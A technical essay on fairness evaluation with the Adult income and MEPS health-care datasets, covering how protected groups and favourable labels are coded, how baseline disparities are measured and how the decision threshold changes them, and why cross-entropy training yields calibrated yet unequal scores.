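A proper forecast needs both years of a panel. In *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data*, Singh and Natesan Ramamurthy (2019) used people's features from the first year to predict whether their medical spending in the second year would be in the top 10%. They trained the model on panel 19 (2014 features and 2015 spending) and tested it on panel 20 (2015 features and 2016 spending). They included only non-Hispanic white and non-Hispanic Black people who took part in all five rounds.

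The researchers left out earlier spending, income and employment, though these strongly predict later spending. They argued that a care programme can address a patient's diabetes but cannot change what the patient spent last year. Logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, reached a balanced accuracy of just under 73%.

In panel 20, 10.7% of white people and 7.1% of Black people were in the top tenth for second-year spending, a ratio of 0.66. In panel 19, the figures were 10.6% and 6.8%, a ratio of 0.64. The ratios in the utilisation task are lower, at 0.49 to 0.55, but results from the two tasks do not belong in the same table because the tasks use different labels and different groups. The toolkit's non-white group also includes Hispanic and Asian people.

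Some researchers drop the cut-off and predict the number of visits, which makes the task a regression. The count keeps information that the yes/no label loses, since the label separates a total of 9 from a total of 10 but treats 10 and 200 the same. With no favourable label, there are no true positive rates to compare, so a researcher might instead measure fairness by checking whether the model underestimates one group's visits more than another's.

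The few very heavy users can dominate the squared error. If a model predicts 5 visits for someone who had 200, the squared error is 38,025, as much as for 4,225 people whose totals it misses by 3. Training on the logarithm of one plus the count greatly reduces their influence. The same mistake then adds about as much error as predicting 5 visits for 26 people who had 2 each. *Story MEPS*, a chapter in an online collection on explaining models, takes the logarithm for the same reason in the related task of predicting a person's total health spending.

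Moving these tasks to newer data requires rebuilding them from AHRQ's files. The panel 28 file makes a new second-year forecast possible. However, AHRQ now sends out the adult questionnaire containing the physical and mental health scales only in odd-numbered years, so a dataset built on 2024 answers may lack the three numerical scores and the depression screen that the toolkit's version uses.

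## Defining the protected groups and the favourable label

A researcher has to decide which groups to compare and which outcome to count as favourable. Toolkits have defaults for both, and most papers accept them. Other defensible choices give noticeably different disparities, even before anyone trains a model.

### Sex and race in Adult

Adult's sex column has two values and its race column has five. The training and test files together contain:

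| Group | People | Share of data | Income above $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 32,650 | 66.8% | 30.4% |
| Women | 16,192 | 33.2% | 10.9% |
| White | 41,762 | 85.5% | 25.4% |
| Black | 4,685 | 9.6% | 12.1% |
| Asian-Pac-Islander | 1,519 | 3.1% | 26.9% |
| Amer-Indian-Eskimo | 470 | 1.0% | 11.7% |
| Other | 406 | 0.8% | 12.3% |

*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) reports the same base rates for men and women, and 15.3% for all non-white people together.

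Women were nearly half of American workers in 1994 but make up only a third of Adult. Becker's income filter is a likely cause. If the survey recorded a married couple's joint income only for the head of the tax filing unit, usually the husband, many working wives would have shown no income and the filter would have removed them. The relationship column, which lists 19,716 husbands and only 2,331 wives, fits this explanation. Comparing men with women in Adult therefore largely means comparing married men with unmarried women.

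Many papers, including *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025), call the sex column "gender". *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) treats the two words as synonyms. This is probably for convenience, since some of the survey's 15 datasets have a "sex" column and others a "gender" column, and a paper that tests several datasets needs one heading for its tables. Researchers may also prefer "gender" because they are concerned with how society treats women. But the column records only whether a person is male or female, not their gender identity, so no result on Adult applies specifically to transgender or non-binary people.

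### Reducing race to two groups

Most studies reduce Adult's five race values to white and non-white. The 2021 survey does the same, and notes that most fairness methods can handle only one protected attribute at a time. *Classification Under Strategic Self-Selection* (2024) keeps several race groups but merges the Amer-Indian-Eskimo category into "Other" because it has so few people.

The non-white group combines Black people, 12% of whom have high incomes, with Asian and Pacific Islander people, whose rate of 27% is higher than that of white people. *FairTest* (2015), which presents a tool that searches data for disparities, reports almost the same rates in half of the dataset.

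How a researcher draws the line changes the parity ratio in the true labels:

| Unprivileged group | Privileged group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All non-white people | White | 0.60 |
| Black | White | 0.48 |
| Black, Amer-Indian-Eskimo and Other | White and Asian-Pac-Islander | 0.47 |

The last coding comes from *Enhancing Fairness and Performance in Machine Learning Models* (2024), which treats the groups with higher incomes as privileged. The initial disparity is considerably larger under this coding than under the white/non-white split, so the same improvement will leave the ratio further from 0.8.

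Merging can also make a method look better than it is. Suppose a researcher adjusts an error-free model to flag white and non-white people at equal rates. The model must then flag about 718 more non-white people. If all of them were Asian or Pacific Islander, it would flag 74% of that group and still only 12% of Black people, but the demographic parity difference between white and non-white people would be zero.

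Papers do not always state how they code the protected groups, but the group sizes can show it. In the rows with no missing values, white people outnumber non-white people by 6.2 to 1 and Black people by 9.2 to 1. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* calls its protected attribute only "race" but gives a ratio of 9.2, so it probably compares Black people with white people and leaves out everyone else.

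Researchers disagree even more about age, so a result "by age" on Adult means little without the cut-offs. The 2026 hiring paper treats people aged 40 or over as disadvantaged because US age discrimination law protects them. *Enhancing Fairness and Performance in Machine Learning Models* also treats the over-40s as the unprivileged group, but its reason is that there are fewer of them, even though they earn more. The 2021 survey compares people aged 25 to 60 with everyone younger or older.

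### White and non-white in MEPS

MEPS records race and Hispanic origin separately. IBM's toolkit counts people as white only if they gave their race as white and are not Hispanic. Everyone else goes into one group, including Black, Asian and Native American people, people of more than one race, and white Hispanic people.

Adult's race column does not record Hispanic origin. A Mexican American who describes herself as white is counted as white in Adult but as non-white in MEPS. When a paper reports that a method narrowed the racial gap on both datasets, the two gaps are between differently defined groups.

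In panel 19, about 17% of people are high users of care, and the rate among people who are not white is 0.49 times the rate among white people. If white people make up between a third and a half of the rows, roughly a quarter of them are high users, compared with an eighth of everyone else. That single figure for everyone else cannot show whether Black, Hispanic and Asian people differ, or whether a mitigation method helped one of these groups while harming another. The toolkit's prepared data keeps only the two-way split, so checking requires going back to AHRQ's files.

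Newer data will divide people differently again. Fabris and colleagues call Adult's "Asian-Pac-Islander" category outdated. The Office of Management and Budget, which sets the federal standard for data on race, split it in 1997 into "Asian" and "Native Hawaiian or Other Pacific Islander". In March 2024 the office combined the questions on race and Hispanic origin into one that allows several answers. It also added a category for Middle Eastern or North African people, whom the old standard counted as white. Agencies were given until 2029 to adopt the changes.

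Once a survey makes this change, the toolkit's rule for "white" will no longer select the same people. Someone who used to answer "white" to one question and "Hispanic" to the other may now choose only "Hispanic", and many people of Middle Eastern descent will no longer be counted as white. If the gap in a new panel differs from that in panel 19, the change in the questionnaire may account for part of the difference.

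### Combinations of sex and race

A model can select men and women at the same rate, and Black and white people at the same rate, and still disadvantage Black women. Suppose it selects 30 of 100 white women, 30 of 100 Black men, 10 of 100 white men and 10 of 100 Black women. Men, women, Black people and white people all have a selection rate of 40 in 200, but Black women are selected only a third as often as white women or Black men. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) calls this "fairness gerrymandering", a term it takes from the computer scientist Michael Kearns and his co-authors.

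In Adult's training file, the gaps of sex and race add up:

| | People | Above $50,000 | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 19,174 | 6,089 | 31.8% |
| White women | 8,642 | 1,028 | 11.9% |
| Black men | 1,569 | 297 | 18.9% |
| Black women | 1,555 | 90 | 5.8% |

Half of the Black people in this file are women, compared with 31% of the white people. The 2021 survey mapped the dependencies between Adult's columns, found a link between sex and race, and suggested that making a classifier fair by sex would also make it fair by race. The table gives little support for this suggestion. If women had high incomes as often as men of their own race, 31.8% of white people and 18.9% of Black people would have high incomes, a gap almost as wide as the present one of 25.6% to 12.4%.

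*FairTest* searched for groups that nobody had defined in advance. It found that among people under 42 who worked fewer than 55 hours a week, Black people were at a particular disadvantage, especially if they worked for the federal government.

Estimates for such narrow groups are imprecise because the groups are small. Adult's test file is half as large as the training file, so it should contain about 45 high-earning Black women. If a model correctly identifies about half of them, its true positive rate has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.15. There are too few high-earning Amer-Indian-Eskimo women for a useful comparison, since even the training file has only 12.

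Larger groups can also be too small. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (2023) trained an income model on newer census data in which 7% of people were Black. The model correctly identified 79% of white high earners and 68% of Black high earners. The tutorial calculates that an auditor would need a sample of 1,379 to detect a gap that large.

#### A test that adapts to group size

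Researchers often judge a gap between groups by a fixed limit, such as 0.1, whether a group has 20 members or 20,000. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) replaces the limit with a statistical test. Ferrara's doctoral thesis, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), makes this test part of a broader case against judging fairness by single numbers.

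The test compares a group's selection rate with that of everyone outside the group. It uses four counts: the people flagged and not flagged inside the group, and the same two counts outside it. If all four are at least 30, the test calculates a confidence interval for the difference in selection rates with a standard large-sample formula. Otherwise, it uses a Bayesian method that starts by treating all possible sets of the four proportions as equally likely, updates that assumption with the counts, and draws many sets of proportions from the updated distribution. Each draw gives a difference in selection rates, and the middle 95% of these differences form the interval. Either way, the test reports a violation only if the interval excludes zero.

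Some groups are too small for the test to detect that a model disadvantages them, however badly it treats them. If a model turns down 90% of people overall, a group needs about 35 members, all turned down, before the test reports a violation. If 35 people were picked at random, all of them would be turned down about 2.5% of the time (0.9³⁵ ≈ 0.025), which is the threshold in each direction for a two-sided 5% test. If the model turns down half of all people, a group of 10 is large enough, provided at least nine are turned down.

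Ferrara and colleagues tried the test on Adult with a boosted-tree classifier and 20 random splits of the data. They examined groups by race, sex and age, and every combination of these. One group's gap exceeded the fixed limit of 0.1, but the test could not distinguish it from chance. The test did detect a gap below 0.1 in a much larger group. Multiplying each gap by the group's share of the population, as Kearns and his co-authors proposed, did not help, because no single limit on the result separated the violations from the rest.

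The test shows only whether a gap is likely to be real. In a very large group it will detect gaps too small to matter, and in a small group, finding no gap is not evidence of fairness. Five races, four age bands and two sexes make 40 combinations, so an auditor testing each one at the 5% level should expect about two false alarms from a model that treats everyone equally.

The paper also equates the four-fifths rule with a limit of 0.2 on the difference between selection rates, although the rule concerns their ratio. In Adult's true labels, the rates for men and women differ by 0.195, just within that limit, but their ratio is 0.36, far below the required 0.8.

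### What makes a label favourable

In Adult, the favourable label is an income above $50,000. Most people would want this to be true of them, but it is a fact about a person's life rather than a decision someone makes about them, such as whether to hire them. A prediction of high income matters only if somebody acts on it.

Papers therefore supply their own decision. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* treats a high income as if it were a decision to advance a job applicant. *A survey of bias in Machine Learning* (2020) suggests that a lender could use the prediction to judge loan applicants' credit risk. Lending is closer to what the label measures, but a false positive could leave someone with a loan they can't repay. Fabris and colleagues call the prediction task contrived and see little social use in it.

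In other applications, a prediction of high income would harm the person. A charity might use it to refuse aid, or a shop to raise its prices. The favourable label is then an income of $50,000 or less, which 89.1% of women and 69.6% of men have. The difference between the groups stays the same size but changes sign, while the ratio of the women's rate to the men's goes from 0.36 to 1.28. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives 0.78, just below the 0.8 needed to pass the four-fifths test. Equal opportunity changes too, because it now compares how often the model correctly classifies women and men with lower incomes.

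The MEPS label is less intuitive, because few people want ten medical visits or nights in hospital in a year. High utilisation counts as favourable only because the imagined care-management programme gives extra help to people predicted to be high users. On that assumption, a model that flags non-white people less often than white people denies them a benefit. If an insurer used the same predictions to set premiums, the people flagged would be charged more, and this would happen more often to the group the toolkit calls "privileged".

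Reversing the favourable label also matters for MEPS. If a quarter of white people and an eighth of everyone else are high users, the ratio of the second group's rate to the first's is 0.5 for high use and 0.875/0.75, or about 1.17, for low use. The low-use ratio passes the four-fifths test in both directions, but the high-use ratio fails it. Whether a disparity is good or bad for a group depends on what happens to the people the model flags, so papers on MEPS need to include that information.

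### Moving the income cut-off

The $50,000 threshold is also a choice. According to Ding and colleagues, the median income in 1994 was $26,000, and $50,000 was at the 76th percentile overall, the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women.

As a result, a logistic regression trained on Adult was more accurate for Black people (91.4%) and women (92.7%) than for people overall (85%). This is unusual, since models often do worse on historically disadvantaged groups, as Ding and colleagues point out. But predicting a low income for everybody would be right for about 88% of Black people and 89% of women, so the model improves on that by only three or four percentage points.

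Ding and colleagues used the dollar incomes in their reconstruction of Adult to test other cut-offs, from $6,000 to $70,000. For each cut-off, they relabelled the data, trained a gradient-boosted decision tree, and measured its accuracy and the gaps between men and women in selection rate and true positive rate. All three varied substantially with the cut-off. Some variation is inevitable because nearly everyone earns more than a very low cut-off and almost nobody earns more than a very high one, so the gap in base rates has to be small at both ends and larger in between.

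They then applied three mitigation methods to the same kind of model, each set to achieve demographic parity. One was an in-processing method, one was a post-processing method, and the third was a pre-processing method called learning fair representations, which re-encodes the data to obscure each person's group while keeping other information. In a second round, they aimed for equal opportunity instead.

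Meeting either fairness goal reduced accuracy much more at cut-offs near $25,000 than near $50,000. The gap in base rates between men and women may explain why. A model that made no errors could equalise selection rates with the fewest wrong predictions by changing predictions only for women, the smaller group. The share of all predictions that became wrong would be the gap in base rates multiplied by women's share of the data. At $50,000 this is 0.195 × 0.332, or 6.5%. At a cut-off where the gap was 0.30, it would be 10%. A real model already makes errors, so its loss of accuracy will differ, but closing a wider gap still tends to reduce accuracy more.

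The conflict between fairness measures also depended on the cut-off. When the in-processing method enforced demographic parity, the violation of equal opportunity rose steadily with the cut-off. Two researchers who chose different cut-offs could therefore run the same method on the same people and disagree about whether improving one kind of fairness worsens the other.

At high cut-offs, so few people had the favourable label that the confidence intervals for equal opportunity became very wide. Ding and colleagues concluded that this made the methods difficult to compare meaningfully.

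The experiment weakens any general claim that rests on Adult alone. For example, a method that achieves parity with almost no loss of accuracy at a $50,000 cut-off may not do so at $25,000. Researchers can easily use the reconstructed data to repeat a test at several cut-offs and report whether the ranking of methods changes.

The same dollar cut-off can define a different task in newer data. Ding and colleagues built ACSIncome, a newer income-prediction task based on the American Community Survey, and kept Adult's $50,000 cut-off so that it could replace Adult. Always predicting the more common label is right 63.1% of the time in the 2018 data, compared with 76% in Adult, because 24 years of inflation made incomes above $50,000 much more common.

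### Adult with three outcomes

Grazioso and colleagues replaced Adult's yes/no label with three classes by splitting the people with incomes of $50,000 or less into two groups by education and keeping the high earners together. They removed the education columns so that the model couldn't use them to infer the class directly. They trained random forests on the complete rows, both to predict all three classes at once and to make a separate yes/no prediction for each class.

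| Class | Share of people | Gap by sex, three-class model | Gap by sex, yes/no model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower income, high school or less | 39.1% | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Lower income, more education | 36.1% | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| High income | 24.8% | 0.27 | 0.26 |

The gaps are absolute differences in selection rate. Grazioso and colleagues report a gap of 0.32 for the three-class model as a whole. They conclude that reducing several outcomes to a yes/no question usually understates unfairness, here by 0.06 for the high-income question.

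Much of that shortfall follows from their definition. Their overall measure is the largest gap in any class, so the gap in a single class of the same model can't exceed it. The location of the largest gap is more informative. It was in the middle income class, where the model placed women far more often than men. This difference isn't visible with the original label, which groups together everyone at or below $50,000.

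It is harder to say whether this is a disadvantage, because these three classes have no clear order from worse to better, unlike loan grades or hospital triage levels. Someone in the middle class has more education than someone in the first and a lower income than someone in the third, and no decision depends on the difference.

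## Training a baseline model and measuring its disparities

A baseline is an ordinary model trained with no attempt to make it fairer. A mitigation method has to improve on the baseline's disparities. On MEPS, the largest published baseline gap in selection rates is about three times the smallest, mostly because researchers used different decision thresholds.

### The steps of a baseline run

In *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, Rivas and Frank (2026) studied attacks that make small changes to a model's inputs, starting with two ordinary models trained on Adult. They split the 45,222 complete rows into 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing, with the same share of high earners in each part. They left sex out of the inputs but kept race, the relationship column and the survey weight.

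Next they standardised the six numerical columns:

z = (x − mean) / standard deviation

The mean and standard deviation come from the training rows only. With the one-hot columns, each person became a list of 102 numbers.

The simpler model was a logistic regression. It multiplies each input by a learned weight, adds the results to a constant b, and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

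p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + … + w₁₀₂x₁₀₂))

This model has 103 adjustable numbers. The other was a small neural network, which computes 64 weighted sums of the inputs, replaces any negative sum with zero, and feeds the results into a final logistic step. It has 6,657 adjustable numbers and can learn how the effect of one input depends on another, for example that long hours matter more in some occupations than in others.

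The researchers trained both models to minimise cross-entropy on batches of 32 people. After each pass through the training data, they measured the loss on the validation rows. They stopped after 40 passes, or earlier if this loss had stopped improving, and kept the version with the lowest loss. They fixed the decision threshold at 0.5 and measured the results on the test rows. They repeated the whole procedure twice more with new random splits.

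### Adult: more accurate for women, but fewer women flagged

The logistic regression predicted a high income for 26.2% of men and 7.3% of women, a parity ratio of 0.28. It correctly identified 61.6% of the high-earning men and 49.4% of the high-earning women. The network predicted a high income for 27.6% of men and 8.9% of women, and it correctly identified more of the high earners of both sexes, 65.2% of the men and 57.2% of the women.

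The published rates for the logistic regression are enough to work out what happened to every 1,000 men and every 1,000 women:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Earn above $50,000 | 314 | 115 |
| Found by the model | 193 | 57 |
| Missed | 121 | 58 |
| Wrongly flagged | 69 | 16 |
| Rightly not flagged | 617 | 869 |
| Accuracy | 81% | 93% |

These figures are close to the accuracy Ding and colleagues measured for their own logistic regression, which was 85% overall and 92.7% for women. Accuracy is higher for women, even though the model flags fewer of them, because most have lower incomes. Of the 926 correct predictions for women, 869 are for lower-income women whom the model did not flag. Compared with flagging nobody, the trained model is about 12 percentage points more accurate for men and 4 points more accurate for women.

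The true positive gap was 12 points for the logistic regression and 8 for the network, but both gaps had a standard deviation of almost 5 points across splits. Each test set contains only about 340 high-earning women, so three splits are too few to show that the network is fairer by this measure.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report baselines by both sex and race in *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*. They trained four kinds of classifier on three random splits and averaged the results, which gave an accuracy of 0.849.

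| | By sex | By race |
|---|---|---|
| Parity gap in the true labels | 0.195 | 0.101 |
| Parity gap in the predictions | 0.181 | 0.098 |
| True positive gap | 0.096 | 0.077 |
| Average odds gap | 0.086 | 0.057 |

The first row comes from the base rates in the full dataset. The parity gap by sex is nearly twice the gap by race, but the gaps in true positive rate are much closer. The true positive rate gap for race is probably less reliable than the one for sex, because a test set of this size has only about 200 high-earning non-white people. Li and colleagues also took the absolute value of each gap before averaging, so chance differences cannot cancel out, and even a model with no real racial gap would show an average of about 0.03.

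Two other baselines have much larger gaps. *FaiR-N* (Sharma, Gee and colleagues, 2020) reports a gap of 0.399 between the sexes in true positive rate for an ordinary network with an accuracy of 0.821. That accuracy is low for Adult, so the network may have had fewer inputs than usual. IBM's toolkit offers a reduced version of the data with little besides age, education, sex and race, and a model trained on it would have to rely more on sex.

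*Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) reports parity gaps of 0.36, 0.40 and 0.42 for unmitigated Adult models, about twice the usual figure. Yet these models give a randomly chosen high earner a higher score than a randomly chosen low earner about 89% of the time, close to the 90% for Rivas and Frank's logistic regression. A lower decision threshold could produce the larger gaps even if the models were the same.

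### MEPS: the toolkit's baselines

The usual baselines for MEPS come from IBM's toolkit, which splits panel 19 into 7,915 people for training, 4,749 for validation and 3,166 for testing. It trains a logistic regression and a random forest of 500 trees, both with the survey weights. For each model, it tests 50 thresholds from 0.01 to 0.50 on the validation set and applies the one with the highest balanced accuracy to the test set.

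| Test results | Logistic regression | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Decision threshold | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.776 | 0.764 |
| Parity ratio | 0.426 | 0.486 |
| Parity difference | −0.261 | −0.219 |
| Equal opportunity difference | −0.223 | −0.114 |
| Average odds difference | −0.206 | −0.139 |

Calculated from the ratio and the difference, the selection rates are about 46% for white people and 19% for non-white people with the logistic regression, and 43% and 21% with the forest. The ratio in the training labels is 0.482, so the forest roughly reproduces the disparity in the data, while the logistic regression widens it.

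The forest has half the logistic regression's equal opportunity gap, and its balanced accuracy is only 0.012 lower, so changing the type of model can reduce a disparity as much as some mitigation methods do. The size of the advantage is uncertain, because the logistic regression's equal opportunity difference at the same threshold was −0.161 on the validation set and −0.223 on the test set. The forest's was −0.106 on the validation set.

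### Why the threshold is 0.19

A threshold of 0.5 maximizes accuracy if the scores are calibrated. Flagging a person with score p is then right with probability p, so it is more likely to be right than wrong only when p is above 0.5.

Balanced accuracy rewards something else. Suppose the data contain P high users and N other people. Flagging one more person with score p raises the expected true positive rate by p/P and lowers the expected true negative rate by (1 − p)/N. Balanced accuracy therefore rises when

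p/P > (1 − p)/N, which is the same as p > P/(P + N).

The right-hand side is the base rate. About 17% of the people in panel 19 are high users, and the weighted share is probably nearer 20%, because white people use more care and tend to have larger survey weights. Thresholds of 0.19 and 0.23 are about what the formula predicts. Using a threshold of 0.19 means counting a missed high user as about four times as bad as wrongly flagging someone (0.81/0.19).

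At a threshold of 0.5, a model finds far fewer high users. In *Bias in Machine Learning Software* (2021), a default model on the 2015 MEPS data, presumably using that threshold, found only 36% of them and wrongly flagged 3% of everyone else. Its accuracy was 0.85, but these rates give a balanced accuracy of only about 0.67.

The toolkit's logistic regression instead finds more high users but wrongly flags more people. If white people are about 60% of the weighted test set and a fifth of the set are high users, the model's published results imply that it finds about 80% of high users and wrongly flags about 24% of everyone else. Its plain accuracy would then be about 77%, slightly below the 80% from flagging nobody. It is still the more useful model for a care programme with plenty of places. A programme with few places would need a higher threshold.

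### What the threshold does to the disparities

*FairRF* (2026) reports MEPS results for an ordinary random forest, and Sharma and colleagues report them for a network with 30 hidden units. The table compares these results with those of the other baselines by race. All gaps are absolute values.

| Baseline | Threshold | Accuracy | Parity gap | True positive gap | Average odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
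| Toolkit, logistic regression | 0.19 | about 0.77 | 0.261 | 0.223 | 0.206 |
| Toolkit, random forest | 0.23 | not given | 0.219 | 0.114 | 0.139 |
| *Bias in Machine Learning Software*, default model | probably 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| *FairRF*, random forest | probably 0.5 | 0.859 | 0.094 | 0.091 | 0.066 |
| Sharma and colleagues, network | 0.5 | 0.848 | not given | 0.104 | 0.064 |
| Du and colleagues, network | 0.5 | 0.862 | not given | not given | 0.105 |

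The models with higher thresholds have much smaller parity differences, but they are not meaningfully fairer. They flag fewer than one person in ten, which leaves little room for a large difference between groups. The parity ratio hardly changes. If white people make up between a third and a half of the rows, the default model's ratio is roughly 0.4, close to the toolkit's 0.426. A researcher who raised the threshold from 0.19 to 0.5 could report a parity difference two thirds smaller, while non-white people remained less than half as likely as white people to get extra help.

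True positive gaps also tend to be smaller at 0.5, although the gaps for the two random forests differ by only about 0.02. These studies used different splits and settings, so the threshold may not explain every difference in the table. A fair test of a mitigation method must use the same rule to set the threshold for the baseline and the mitigated model, and ideally report the gaps at several thresholds.

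Han, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Retiring ΔDP*, use a tiny example to make the same point. Four people have scores of 0.35, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.65. The first and third belong to one group and the second and fourth to the other. With a threshold of 0.5, one person from each group passes and the parity gap is zero. With a threshold of 0.6, only the fourth person passes and the gap is 0.5. (The paper prints 0.67, apparently by mistake.)

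Han and colleagues propose measuring the area between the two groups' cumulative score curves, which equals the average parity gap over all thresholds from 0 to 1. This prevents a model from looking fair because of one convenient threshold. But the average weights a threshold of 0.95, which no care programme would use, as heavily as one of 0.19. For a particular use, the gaps at a few realistic thresholds are more informative.

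### A parity ratio that does not fit

Du and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 50 units on MEPS. Its accuracy of 0.862 is ordinary for this task. Its summed odds gap of −0.210 is larger in magnitude than the 0.127 implied by the figures of Sharma and colleagues, but not implausibly so. Its parity ratio of 0.866 is odd because it is about twice the toolkit's and would pass the four-fifths test before any mitigation.

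The threshold is an unlikely explanation. The network predicts the more probable label, which amounts to a threshold of 0.5, and the default model above had a ratio of only about 0.4 at what was probably the same threshold. Du and colleagues do not mention survey weights, but omitting them should not double the ratio either, since the ratio compares rates calculated within each group.

The ratio is also hard to reconcile with the paper's other results. Suppose a quarter of white people and an eighth of non-white people are high users, and a model flags 45% of high users and 4% of everyone else in both groups. It would flag 14.3% of white people and 9.1% of non-white people, a ratio of 0.64. An odds gap that disadvantages non-white people would normally lower the ratio further.

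A much higher false positive rate for non-white people could raise it again, but a result in the paper's appendix suggests the opposite. In a deliberately biased version of the network, scores for high use averaged 0.075 lower for non-white low users than for white low users.

Counting the other label would resolve the conflict. Take an invented network that produces these results:

| | White | Non-white |
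|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| High users | 250 | 125 |
| High users found | 125 | 44 |
| Wrongly flagged | 55 | 9 |
| Predicted high use | 180 | 53 |
| Predicted low use | 820 | 947 |

Its summed odds gap is −0.21 and its accuracy is about 0.87, both close to the published figures. For high use, its parity ratio is 53/180, or 0.29. For low use, the white rate divided by the non-white rate is 820/947, or 0.866. The counts were chosen to match, so they show only that this explanation is possible. The explanation would also mean that the calculation reversed both the label and the order of the groups in the paper's formula, which divides the non-white rate of favourable predictions by the white rate.

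The paper does not make clear which predictions Du and colleagues counted to get 0.866. They released code that uses MEPS as its example, so another researcher could check. Until someone does, the 0.866 should not be compared directly with the toolkit's 0.426, and any improvement measured from it is little evidence of how often non-white people would be offered extra care.

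## Why training with cross-entropy produces these disparities

Ordinary models trained on Adult and MEPS predict the favourable label less often for women and non-white people than for men and white people, and they miss a larger share of the women and non-white people who have that label. This can happen even when training works as intended, because cross-entropy is lowest when every score equals the true probability of the favourable label, and in both datasets that probability is lower on average for the unprivileged group.

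### The score that minimises the loss

Take all the people who share one set of features, and let q be the share of them who have the favourable label. A model has to give them all the same score, p, because it cannot tell them apart. Its average cross-entropy on these people is

L(p) = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

and the slope of this curve is

dL/dp = (p − q) / (p(1 − p)).

The slope is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above q, so the loss is lowest at p = q. If 30 of 100 people with the same features earn above $50,000, q is 0.3. A score of 0.3 then gives an average loss of 0.611, compared with 0.639 for a score of 0.2 and 0.693 for a score of 0.5.

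Suppose that a model of Adult has sex as its only input. Its average loss is lowest, at 0.525, when it gives each group its base rate, which is 0.304 for men and 0.109 for women. Giving everyone the overall rate of 0.239 would remove the gap between men's and women's scores but raise the loss to 0.550. Training therefore moves the scores apart, even though the loss formula has no term for sex.

In logistic regression the effect is exact. When the model is trained to the lowest loss, with no penalty on large weights, the errors (score minus label) add up to zero over the people who have a 1 in any given yes/no column. So if one column marks women, their average score in the training data equals the share of them with high incomes. The same holds for husbands, graduates and every other category with its own column.

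### How accurate scores lead to unequal decisions

A decision threshold can widen a gap in the data that the scores only reproduce. In this invented example, each score equals the share of people with that score who have high incomes, so 70% of the people who score 0.7 have high incomes.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| People scoring 0.7 | 300 | 80 |
| High earners among them | 210 | 56 |
| Everyone else | 700, scoring 0.13 | 920, scoring 0.06 |
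| High earners among them | 91 | 55 |
| All high earners | 301 | 111 |
| Flagged at a threshold of 0.5 | 300 | 80 |
| True positive rate | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| False positive rate | 0.13 | 0.03 |

The ratio of women's to men's favourable rates is 0.37 in the labels but 0.27 in the predictions. The average scores, 0.11 for women and 0.30 for men, have the same ratio as the labels. The ratio falls when the threshold turns every low score into a "no", which misclassifies half of the high-earning women but fewer than a third of the high-earning men.

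These results are similar to those of Rivas and Frank's logistic regression on Adult, which had a parity ratio of 0.28 and true positive rates of 0.62 and 0.49. The similarity shows that gaps this large can arise even when a model's scores are accurate, though it doesn't prove that their model's scores were.

Lowering the threshold would not necessarily help. At 0.1, the model in the example would flag all 1,000 men and the same 80 women. Real scores are spread more evenly, so moving a threshold usually has a less abrupt effect.

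### Why ordinary training favours group calibration

The scores in the example are calibrated separately for men and for women. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, work out when ordinary training can be expected to produce such scores. They compare a model with an ideal score, the true probability given both the features and the group, and prove that

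calibration gap ≤ 4 × √(excess loss / κ).

The calibration gap is the average distance between a score and the actual rate of favourable labels among people in the same group with that score. The excess loss is the model's expected loss minus that of the ideal score, and κ is a constant that depends on the loss function (1 for squared error). A model whose loss is close to the minimum must have scores close to the true probabilities, so it can't be badly calibrated for either group.

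The guarantee is loose. With squared error, an excess loss of only 0.001 allows a calibration gap of up to 0.13. The corresponding bound for a single group weakens as the group gets smaller. Evidence that real models are calibrated therefore has to come mainly from experiments.

Liu and colleagues trained logistic regressions on 80% of Adult, sorted people into ten bands by score, and compared the share of high earners in each band across groups. Even without the group column, the 95% confidence intervals for groups defined by sex or by race overlapped in every band, and calibration was only slightly worse than with the column. The intervals also overlapped in most or all bands for groups defined by age, education, type of employer, working hours, or race and sex combined. But overlapping intervals are a lenient test, especially in high-score bands that contain few women.

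The researchers then varied the number of training examples. With more data, men and women with the same score had more similar actual rates of high income, and so did the racial groups. But the separation gap, the difference in average scores between groups with the same true label, did not shrink and stayed well above zero.

A second theorem explains why. For the ideal score,

separation gap ≥ (unexplained share of the label's variance) × (average distance of the groups' base rates from the overall rate).

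In the invented example, this minimum is 0.64 × 0.095, or about 0.06. More data cannot reduce it, because it depends on how well the features predict income and how far apart the base rates are. A trained model can fall below the minimum only by an amount that shrinks with its excess loss.

#### When training does not give calibrated scores

Minimising cross-entropy guarantees calibration only if the model is flexible enough. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which logistic regression is miscalibrated. Each person has a single feature, spread evenly between −3 and 1 for the half labelled "no" and between −1 and 3 for the half labelled "yes". The true probability of "yes" is 0 below −1, 0.5 between −1 and 1, and 1 above that. Logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve, so most of its scores are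 wrong.

They also prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of its scores alone would lower the loss. Researchers can therefore check calibration for each group by fitting a correction to that group's scores on held-out data and testing whether it lowers the loss on new data.

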